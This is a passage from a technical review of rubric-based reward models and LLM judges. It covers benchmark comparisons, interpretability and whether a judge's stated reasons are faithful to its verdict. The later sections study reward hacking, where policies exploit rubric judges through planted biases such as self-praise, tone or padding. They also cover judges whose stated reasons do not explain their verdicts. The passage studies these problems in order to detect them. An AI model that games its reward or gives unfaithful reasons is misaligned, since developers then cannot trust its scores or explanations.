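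Lower safety scores account for most of the deficit of Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW. Without safety, they are level with JudgeLRM. The cause is more likely to be their reinforcement learning than their use of criteria. That training used only the general-domain part of OpenRubrics and may have weakened the base model's ability to judge when to refuse. Rubric-RM, which did not receive this training, also writes its rubric from the prompt alone and does about as well on safety as the direct judges. Nobody has tested whether the training is the cause.

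The models in the table share a base model but not training data, and the test conditions may not suit them all equally. Chen and colleagues switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, to match how they trained RightDiff, and capped outputs at 2,048 tokens. This doesn't seem to have hurt the rubric-based models on chat. Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW score within two points of the figures in their own papers on every chat subset, and Rubric-RM within about four. The papers' conclusions therefore differ mostly because they count different subsets.

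RightDiff, which derives its criteria from differences between the two answers, averages 81.1% and does well on both Chat-Hard (82.6%) and safety. It was trained on about 55,000 comparisons spanning chat, safety, mathematics and code. Without a direct judge trained on the same comparisons, it's impossible to tell how much of its lead comes from the criteria.

The table also omits strong competitors, including CDRRM, which the RightDiff paper cites. According to its own paper, CDRRM's fine-tuned 8B version scores 92.0% on RewardBench and 85.8% on RM-Bench, against 86.1% and 76.1% for RightDiff. The CDRRM paper also lists a scalar model of the same size, Skywork-Reward, that averages 81.3% on the two benchmarks, slightly above RightDiff. Different teams ran these tests, so small gaps mean little, but the results contradict RightDiff's claim to surpass all open-source reward models.

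### The tables in the rubric papers

The papers on Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW use the same ten subsets. Five of the subsets test instruction following, and none focuses on safety, mathematics or code. For two of the five, FollowBench and InfoBench, the researchers made each pair by sampling from a single model until they had an answer that met every stated constraint and another that broke some. A list of the prompt's constraints is therefore almost enough to identify the better answer in these pairs.

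On these subsets, Rubric-RM averages 70.1%, RUBRIC-ARROW 73.1% and Rubric-ARM 74.8%. The best 7B direct or borderline judge, a version of RM-R1, gets 61.7%, and a 7B version of JudgeLRM gets 53.8%. JudgeLRM drops from first place in the RightDiff table to last here mainly because the mathematics and safety subsets are missing.

The rubric-based models also benefit from other choices. They use Qwen3-8B, while the leading 7B version of RM-R1 uses the older Qwen2.5. Their best averages, between 73.0% and 76.2%, come from a majority vote over five runs, which none of the direct judges received. Baseline scores also differ between papers. The same 7B version of RM-R1 gets 83.0% on RewardBench's Chat subset in the OpenRubrics paper and 94.1% in the RightDiff paper.

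However, extra computation does not explain the lead. In a timing test on 100 prompts by Jiang and colleagues, RUBRIC-ARROW took 28 seconds and JudgeLRM took 26, while the 7B versions of RM-R1 took between 171 and 260. The lead also holds, though it is smaller, on prompts unlike the training data. WritingPreferenceBench tests creative and functional writing, which none of the models had trained for. On this benchmark, Xu and colleagues report 63.2% for Rubric-ARM, 60.3% for Rubric-RM and 59.8% for RM-R1.

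The OpenRubrics paper also contains a more direct test of rubrics, using off-the-shelf models. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged the pairs once without a rubric and once with rubrics written by GPT-4.1-Mini. Its average accuracy rose from 64.9% to 71.3% with the rubrics. It fell 10 points on the easy Chat subset and rose 8 on Chat-Hard. About 70% of the net gain came from two subsets of RewardBench 2, and the average gain over the other eight was 2.3 points.

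One of those two subsets was Precise IF, where the judge scored only 13.2% without a rubric, about half what guessing would give. The low score may partly reflect how the researchers turned pairwise verdicts into a choice among four.

The same pair of models did far worse when the judge scored each answer separately against the rubric, averaging 42.1%. On one set of pairs, accuracy was 26.4%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The likely reason is that ties count as errors. The format of the judgment can evidently matter more than whether the judge uses a rubric.

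In another controlled comparison, for CDRRM, Liu and colleagues compared a direct judge with two rubric-based ones, all on Qwen3-8B. The "one-step" version uses a generator trained on rubrics that the larger model wrote without first describing the answers. The third benchmark, RMB, covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
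| One-step rubric | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| CDRRM, judge not fine-tuned | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The one-step rubric adds 6.3 points on RewardBench but no more than 1 on either of the other benchmarks. The full method adds much more on all three, although its generator has both answers as input and can write criteria based on the differences between them. In one of the paper's examples, the worse answer breaks off in the middle of a sentence, and the first criterion practically identifies it by requiring a summary that is not "cut off mid-sentence".

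In a fairer control, an equally well-trained model would read both answers and pass a free-form critique to the judge. Without that control, the best comparison in the paper is with BR-RM, an 8B model that the researchers class as generative rather than rubric-based. It averages 85.2%, 0.6 points below CDRRM with an untuned judge and 1.8 below the fully fine-tuned version.

### The same judges with human rubrics

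*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled test. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing benchmarks, mostly on chat, coding and science. For each prompt, two experts independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into one rubric, usually with four to six criteria. Seven language models then judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric.

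| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Self-written rubrics helped every judge, but usually not by much. DeepSeek gained 19 points and GPT-4o-mini 6.5, while the other five gained between 1.6 and 4.4. Replacing the self-written rubric with the human one added another 22 to 28 points.

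DeepSeek's gain was also uneven. Its accuracy rose from 32.3% to 62.9% on instruction following and from 26.5% to 61.3% on chat, but fell slightly on science (56.0% to 55.6%) and safety (33.8% to 31.3%). This is roughly the same pattern as in the RightDiff table, and here the judge is the same throughout.

The researchers deliberately kept pairs that expose the weaknesses of judges without a rubric. In many pairs, for example, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. This selection explains why some judges score below 50%, and the benefit of a rubric would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. It is also unclear what the baseline measures. The paper describes it as a verdict without explicit reasoning, but the prompt in its appendix asks the judge to compare the answers and explain its reasoning first.

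More computation did not close the gap between self-written and human rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57%. Letting the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria, and 85.3% with eight.

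To find out what was wrong with the generated rubrics, Zhang and colleagues measured their fidelity, meaning how closely they matched the experts' criteria. A language model judged whether each generated criterion tested the same thing as one of the experts' criteria. The researchers evaluated five published prompting methods for generating rubrics this way, including one based on OpenRubrics that does not use the trained Rubric-RM.

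| Method | Human criteria recovered | Generated criteria with no human match | Combined score (F1) | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 35.4% | 54.1% | 38.3 | 4.4 |
| CheckEval | 53.8% | 68.7% | 38.2 | 14.6 |
| OpenRubrics prompt | 47.5% | 72.6% | 31.5 | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 40.4% | 76.2% | 28.3 | 13.2 |
| TICK | 26.3% | 74.1% | 24.8 | 6.3 |

CheckEval, which starts from high-level criteria written by people, recovered the most human criteria but still missed nearly half. The researchers call generated criteria that match none of the experts' criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh because some may be sensible criteria that the experts left out, or merely broader versions of theirs. Human checkers agreed with the automatic matching 79% of the time.

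Fidelity also predicted accuracy poorly. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the OpenRubrics prompt reached 58.1% accuracy and RocketEval 56.6%, although RocketEval had the higher fidelity score.

The human rubrics may help partly because they contain insights the judges lacked. One prompt asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL query, a command to a database, into the format of another database. The experts' rubric requires the answer to say that covering every case is unrealistic. Recognizing this is the hardest part of judging the answers, and the expert who wrote the criterion had already done it. The gap between human and self-written rubrics therefore reflects understanding of the task as well as skill at writing criteria. Models newer than these seven may well have narrowed the gap.

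Even with a human rubric, no judge scored much above 85%. In some of the remaining errors, the judge interpreted the rubric correctly but didn't follow it. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The judge's output acknowledged that answer B did not provide one, but the judge still chose B for its better explanation. Explicit aggregation with a large enough weight on that criterion would have prevented this error.

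### Rubrics that mislead the judge

A bad rubric can be worse than none, as GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on JudgeBench showed. RubricBench helps to explain how this happens.

One user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so the answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total beats the one that asks for the rate.

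The same thing happens with requests that a model should refuse. If the generator turns the request into a list of things to deliver, a refusal fails nearly every item in the rubric. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly on only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs with generated rubrics, compared with about 90% with human rubrics. Two models that worked without a separate rubric, FARE and a 32B version of RM-R1, scored 63.6% and 60.0%.

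Poor rubrics can also mislead people. Two human evaluators who judged 100 of the pairs for Zhang and colleagues were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy on these pairs likewise fell from 83% to 54%. This is good evidence that the generated criteria were at fault, because the same people judged accurately with the human-written ones.

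The prompt for the OpenRubrics method probably made matters worse. It told judges to base their entire evaluation on the checklist, so a judge was not allowed to overrule a criterion it had identified as bad. A direct judge has no such constraint, and a rubric-based judge would need some way to reject criteria that do not fit the request.

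## Tests of whether the stated reasons explain the verdict

In one RubricBench example, a judge acknowledged that an answer failed a criterion and then chose that answer anyway. The rubric was readable but did not explain the choice, a distinction that papers on rubric-based models often pass over. Liu and colleagues, for instance, call the evaluation in rubric-based models such as CDRRM "transparent and interpretable", yet they define the reward as a learned function of the prompt, the two answers and the criteria, and such a function can ignore the criteria.

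### Four meanings of "interpretable"

A judge is interpretable in the weakest sense if people can read its output. It is also traceable if a known rule determines the total score from its parts. With the Moon rubric and explicit aggregation, answer A scores 0.74 only because it loses 0.26 for having no familiar comparison.

The other two senses, faithfulness and simulatability, are harder to satisfy. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) defines faithfulness as whether an explanation reflects the real process behind a decision, and simulatability as whether a reader can predict the decision. Neither guarantees the other. Someone who has noticed that a scalar model gives long answers higher scores may predict its choices quite well without any explanation, while a judge's stated reasons could be faithful even if nobody could have foreseen them.

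| Design | Readable reasons | Total traceable to parts | Stated reasons must produce the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | No | No | Gives no reasons |
| Direct generative judgment | If it reasons in prose | No | No |
| Rubric-RM, CDRRM, RM-R1 on chat | Yes, with criteria | No | No |
| RightDiff | Yes, with a verdict per criterion | No, the judge weighs the verdicts | No |
| Explicit aggregation | Yes, with a verdict per criterion | Yes | Only from the criterion verdicts to the total |

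Explicit aggregation gives the strongest guarantee that the stated reasons explain the verdict, but the guarantee covers only how the criterion scores combine. Each score is itself a direct judgment, as opaque as a direct judgment of the whole answer. If the judge gives answer B a 1 for "uses a comparison that a ten-year-old would know", the arithmetic shows exactly what that 1 contributed to the verdict, but not whether the judge was responding to the torch comparison or to B's friendly tone.

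No design guarantees simulatability, meaning that a reader can predict the model's verdicts. A reader can predict the verdict on a 25-word limit by counting, but most criteria leave more room for interpretation. Judges also differ in how strictly they apply even explicit criteria, so a reader has to know the judge as well as the rubric to predict a score. In a case study in *Judging the Judges* (2026), an essential rubric item required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini still rated the answer leniently. None of the experiments described below tested whether people could predict a reward model's next verdict.

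A faithful explanation can also be poor advice. Arunkumar V studied rule systems, such as eligibility rules for public housing, in which any of several rules can block an application. A family whose assets are too high and who also owns a suitable home may be told only about the assets, fix that, and be refused again. In cases with several grounds for refusal, 20 language models wrote 17,859 explanations that fully named at least one true ground, and 37% of these would have left an applicant who followed them still refused. A rubric that an answer must satisfy in full has the same problem if the judge reports only one of several failures. The problem is less severe with a weighted sum, because fixing any failed criterion raises the score by a known amount as long as the other verdicts stay the same.

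### ArmoRM's readable scores

A reward model doesn't need to write text to be traceable. ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), has 19 outputs, each trained to predict ratings on a separate objective. A second small network, the gate, reads the prompt and sets the weights. In simplified form, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{19} g_j(x)\, s_j(x,y)$$

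where $s_j$ is the score on objective $j$ and $g_j$ is its weight for this prompt. This is close to the formula for explicit aggregation, with learned scores in place of verdicts and learned weights in place of written ones. A developer can see which objectives raised an answer's score and by how much.

The names of ArmoRM's objectives may not accurately describe what its outputs measure. The researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model that others had trained on overall preferences, froze it, and fitted a single linear layer on top. The "correctness" output is therefore the best linear prediction of people's correctness ratings from features learned for another purpose. It could depend on length or tone where these correlate with correctness in the data. The 19 objectives are also fixed, so ArmoRM cannot represent a requirement such as "no more than 25 words" as a separate item.

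ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench and remains a common baseline. In the RightDiff comparison, it averages 79.1% over RewardBench and RM-Bench, above Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW, though two of those three score higher than its 67.7% on RM-Bench. The same paper groups ArmoRM with scalar models that it says give no explicit account of why they prefer an answer, but this is wrong for ArmoRM. Later work mostly uses criteria written in words for each prompt, which are more flexible, but it often lacks the arithmetic link that ArmoRM has between the component scores and the total score.

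*reward-lens* (2026) tracked the score difference between two answers through the layers of ArmoRM and a Skywork scalar model, and recorded where it first reached half its final size. In the Skywork model, this happened about 90% of the way through, regardless of which quality the answers differed in. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average and the depth varied much more, which the researchers attribute to the gate. This method locates where a preference forms in the model, but does not establish that the "correctness" output responds to correctness.

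### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models almost never combined a correct answer with invalid reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number. However, on pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences, models often picked the right winner but gave a flawed critique.

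Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how closely judge models' reasons match people's. They had GPT-5 split each human explanation in HelpSteer3 into separate points and kept examples with three to seven. A judge then listed its five main reasons before naming a winner, and another model matched these to the human points, using each reason at most once. The score, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons matched.

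The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human experts' points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost half of o3's. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models chose the answer that the experts preferred. o3's rationale included the other answer's failure to keep to the limit and its omission of the product's name, and it recovered three of the four human points. o3-mini's rationale recovered none. It cited the winner's emojis and a heading that labeled the advertisements "Under 100 Characters", but o3-mini did not check their length.

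The ranking of models does not seem to depend much on which model does the matching. Two matching models gave nearly identical scores, and the ranking was also similar on 207 creative-writing examples that other annotators had labelled.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO using two different rewards. The first depended only on whether the verdict was correct. The second multiplied that reward by a score for the judge's reasons, which was higher when reasons that matched human ones appeared near the top of its list. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. The reward for correct verdicts rose almost identically in both runs, so a developer who tracked only that reward would have missed the difference in consistency.

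Training also changed the content of the reasons. Before training, 17.8% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. After training on verdicts alone, 62.0% did, as if the judge had chosen a winner first and justified the choice afterward. After training with the combined reward, 0.05% did. The combined reward also made the judge more accurate. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 86.7% instead of 83.6% on RM-Bench and 79.1% instead of 70.0% on JudgeBench.

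### Spurious correctness and training results

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ask a stricter yes-or-no question, namely whether the judge's reasoning identifies the decisive points in a reference explanation. They define spurious correctness as

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with reasoning that misses the reference}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

and the fidelity score as the share of all pairs on which both verdict and reasoning are right. A judge with 74.1% accuracy and 40.0% spurious correctness has a fidelity score of 44.5%.

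On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on, 37.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 59.0% for RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, although their accuracies were within two points of each other. RM-R1 writes its own criteria on chat prompts, but its two 32B versions still scored 32.9% and 50.7%. Both follow the same procedure for writing criteria, so the underlying model evidently matters a great deal.

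Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it also wrote the reference explanations and graded whether judgments matched them. For HelpSteer3 it condensed the reviews of several human annotators, and for the other two datasets it was told only which answer was preferred. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can have more than one valid explanation, but argue that this matters little in practice because other strong models also have low rates. Those low rates are some reassurance, but strong models could also explain preferences in ways that are similar to each other and different from people's.

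RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, so the researchers used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse. Spurious correctness may not fully explain the difference, because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch of families can hurt training.

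A comparison between two trained 8B judges avoids this problem. Training rewarded one judge for correct verdicts alone and the other, which used the R-Align method, only when the verdict was correct and the reasoning matched the reference. Their accuracy differed by less than one point on each of the three benchmarks, but spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 44.6% for the verdict-only judge and 34.6% for the R-Align judge. Over eight tests, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge averaged 57.6 and the one trained with the R-Align judge averaged 59.7. The untrained Qwen3-8B judge produced a policy that averaged 58.1, so training on verdicts alone made the judge slightly worse for training policies. The gap between the two methods was similar with 14B judges, at 59.4 against 61.7.

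Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, average policy performance correlated at 0.947 with the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 and at only 0.366 with accuracy. There were only a handful of models, several made by the same team, so the exact figures mean little. Wang and colleagues also found a gain. In pairwise comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard, the policy trained with their combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, against 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error margins. The combined-reward judge was also more accurate, so better verdicts could account for some of the gain.

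### Rewarding the right differences

Both of those papers trained judges that reason freely. In RightDiff, the judge instead writes a rubric and gives a verdict on each criterion. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned this judge on 50,000 examples, then trained it further with GRPO on 5,000 pairs near the limit of its ability. The fine-tuned model had judged each of these pairs correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

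For each pair, the researchers had a list of $K$ pieces of reference evidence, taken from the teacher model's own differences and criteria. The reward for one judgment is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in\sigma^\star} s_{ij}$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the judge picks the right winner and 0 otherwise, $s_{ij}$ measures how well the judge's claim $i$ matches reference item $j$, from 0 to 1, and $\sigma^\star$ is the best one-to-one pairing of claims with items. Only the first $\min(M,K)$ of the judge's $M$ claims count.

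Suppose the reference evidence for the Moon pair has two items: B breaks the word limit, and B uses a comparison that a child would know. The preferred answer is A. A judge that picks A and begins with "B has more than 25 words" and "A is shorter" earns 0.5, because both claims concern length and only one can match the first item. Adding ten more claims would not help, since only the first two count. A judge that finds both items but picks B earns nothing.

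Each part of the reward mattered. In the table, "sum" means the researchers added the verdict and evidence scores instead of multiplying them.

| Training of RightDiff (8B) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Verdict reward only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Verdict and evidence, sum | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% | 3.8 |
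| Full reward without the cap on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Full reward without one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts raised its RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 points but nearly doubled spurious correctness. Its score fell on RM-Bench, which pits substance against style, so someone testing on RewardBench alone would have seen only an improvement.

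Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on HelpSteer3 pairs on which human annotators agreed. The fine-tuned judge recalled 68.3% of the core evidence. Training on verdicts alone reduced this to 54.1%, even though accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%. The full method raised recall to 79.6% and accuracy to 77.7%. A model that was only instructed to use the same format recalled 42.1%, so asking for differences and criteria is not enough to get the right ones.

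People chose the preferred answers in this test, but a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference evidence. The test also measures much of what the full method was trained to produce. A judge that learned to phrase evidence the way large Qwen models do would score higher even if its decisions were no better grounded. But the rise in accuracy suggests the improvement went beyond phrasing.

The three papers agree on the main effect of training, with one exception.

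| Judge and measure | Before | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, human points recovered | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B, spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B, spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| RightDiff, spurious correctness | 11.5% | 21.6% | 5.1% |
| RightDiff, core evidence recalled on HelpSteer3 | 68.3% | 54.1% | 79.6% |

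The rates can't be compared between papers because the references and matching models differ, so RightDiff's low rates don't show that rubrics make judges reason better. The direction of change is more informative. When training rewarded only the verdict, the reasoning of a judge that wrote differences, criteria and criterion verdicts became less grounded in the evidence, much as it did for the free-form judges. The reward used in training appears to matter more than whether the output is written as a rubric.

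### Good reasons can still be decoration

All of these measures test whether a judge gives the reasons that a person or a strong model would give. They do not test faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasons explain the verdict. In an illustration from R-Align, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues count this as spurious correctness. But if the list did sway the judge, the explanation was faithful, and the fault was that the judge gave weight to the list. Training could teach the judge to mention empathy while bulleted lists still determined its verdicts.

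Wang and colleagues found that a judge rewarded only for listing the right reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for the verdict fixes this mismatch during training. However, a judge can still receive the full reward when its stated reasons differ from the ones it used to decide, as long as both lead to the labelled answer.

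RightDiff hides the full answers while the training criteria are written, but this safeguard does not apply to the trained judge, which reads both answers from the start. The judge's only safeguard is an instruction to weigh the criterion verdicts and cite no other considerations. The instruction makes the judge less likely to choose criteria that fit a verdict it has already reached, but does not rule this out.

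### Changing the criterion and watching the verdict

Changing a criterion while keeping everything else fixed shows whether it affects the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets out two requirements for a valid judge: its verdict should stay the same after an irrelevant edit and change after a relevant one. Most earlier tests checked only the first requirement. When the researchers tested both on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, judges were much better at keeping their verdicts after irrelevant edits than at changing them after relevant ones.

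Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the rubric criterion it is given. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether an answer met a single criterion from HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. When another model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, the judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. In a separate test, they kept the criterion and wrote one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts for 37.7% of 493 pairs.

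These results are poor, but 100% would be too high a target. If an answer never mentions emergency care, the correct verdict is no for both "recommends emergency care" and "recommends against emergency care". The 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the reversed texts may also have made mistakes, although the researchers looked over its work. The low rate for reversed answers is more worrying because the two answers were meant to differ on exactly the point in question.

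Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. This could mean that a criterion's wording sways the judge, or equally that some criteria are harder to meet, which a classifier would also learn from a perfect judge.

The verdicts of stronger judges depend much more on the rubric's content. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade security reports in which the researchers had planted the flaws, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every check. Changing only the rubric moved the pass rate of correct reports from 2% to 100%. Swapping one Claude model for another usually changed the rate by a few percentage points.

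They also added hand-written checks to a rubric in stages. The judge caught 52.1% of the flawed reports with two checks, 74.0% with four, and all of them with six, while 95.8% of correct reports passed at every stage. Without any checks, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had left out a finding. The added checks therefore caused the judge to fail reports it would otherwise have passed. This is better evidence of faithfulness than any match between explanations, though these were clear factual checks, which are probably the easiest kind to follow.

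For rubrics in which every check must pass, the paper gives an exact rule for dividing responsibility. If an answer fails the set of checks $F$, each check in $F$ receives a share of

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{|F|}$$

and all others receive zero. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Imagine adding the checks in random order. The first failed check to arrive is the one that sinks the answer, and each is equally likely to come first. Removing a check rescues an answer only if no other check failed it, assuming that the judge's remaining verdicts don't change.

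Reading a rubric's checks is a poor way to judge how much each one contributes to the verdict. When Asgari and colleagues let a model revise its rubrics, it deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct output.

Some criteria in a rubric have no measurable effect on the judge's overall results. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service agents with five criteria, which the researchers removed one at a time. Removing "Request Fulfillment" lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 75.8%. Removing "Authentication", "Order Verification" or "User Communication" changed neither accuracy nor the rate of wrongly passed runs. Yet in one of the paper's examples, the judge's stated reason for failing an agent is "Order Verification". Since removing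 that criterion didn't change the totals, the judge would probably have failed the agent without it. The researchers fairly say that an opaque judge can't offer this kind of insight, though they gained it by deleting criteria rather than reading them.

The test can also add something that should not matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of summaries that mostly had the same content, with one summary padded or made more confident in tone. They compared three ways of judging. The first asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The second told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third made the judge write notes on each criterion with quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing them.

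| Effect of padding one summary | Direct verdict | Verdict with criteria | Notes fixed before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in verdicts towards the padded summary, in points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echo the padding, e.g. as "detail" | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Naming criteria made the small judges easier to mislead, apparently because they counted length as "completeness". The criteria did help when nothing was there to mislead the judges, who then correctly labelled equal summaries as ties in 71% to 84% of cases, compared with almost none when they gave a direct verdict. Judges whose notes were fixed before the verdict did better on both counts. The study covers only summaries and reports no error margins, and the method with fixed notes changes several things at once, including how the scores are combined. The results still suggest that a written criterion constrains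 a judge more when the judge has to commit to its evidence before it chooses a winner.

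## Using criterion scores to find faults in a reward

The practical reason for wanting an interpretable reward is to notice when it rewards the wrong behavior. Criterion scores could help even if the judge's written reasons are unreliable, because a developer can watch each score rise or fall during training. But they can't directly reveal a fault that no criterion covers, such as responses becoming less warm when the Moon rubric omits warmth.

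### What the separate scores show

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for grading with rubrics, unrelated to the Auto-Rubric method tested on RubricBench. Rao and Callison-Burch used it to train Qwen3-4B on instruction following, with 402 prompts that had an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each, written by experts. Judging with Gemini 3 Flash cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

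On 81 validation prompts, the mean rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best checkpoint. The separate scores showed that criteria about style, phrasing and format gained the most, while some about content and facts stayed unmet. A developer with only the total score would have seen a modest general improvement.

This evidence is weak because the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword and chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same prompts on which they measured the gain. When a second judge graded fresh answers, the gain shrank to 0.023, which chance could explain. The curves also don't show why the factual criteria lagged. The reward may have favoured format, or facts may be harder for a small model to learn. The researchers did not test these explanations by changing the reward and training again.

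Separate verdicts are more clearly useful for checking the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts with reference labels on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge's total scores ranked the answers much as the labels did, with a correlation of 0.81. But on the length criterion, it detected 70% of the answers labelled too brief and only 14% of those labelled too long. A policy trained on that criterion could pad its answers with little risk of a penalty.

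Grouping criteria by type can also help explain a failure. In a training run from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trained policy scored higher on the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that about 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that require something to be present. The policy's success on these rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on criteria that require something to be absent declined. These results suggest giving the second type more weight, but the judges without the rubric exposed the problem.

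*Rubric Dropout* (2026) builds a similar outside check into training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family regrades the policy's answers. The researchers record the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. A gap between the two judges' total scores would also be a warning, but the disputed criteria show a developer which judgments to check.

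### Planting a fault and looking for it

In an ordinary training run nobody knows exactly what is wrong with the judge, so it is hard to tell whether a detector has found the real problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by planting the fault themselves. (They are a different team from the one that measured rationale consistency.) In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

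$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary rubric score, $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, a friendly or blessing tone, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench.

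Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated its onset to the first step at which two signals were both above their thresholds: the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

Policies learned to exploit features sooner when those features already tended to accompany good answers. Self-praise was rarer in good answers than in poor ones early in training, and hacking began only after step 450 on both datasets. The features behind the word and tone biases were only slightly rarer in good answers, if at all, and hacking began by step 116. A policy may therefore first find the shortcuts that look most like real improvement.

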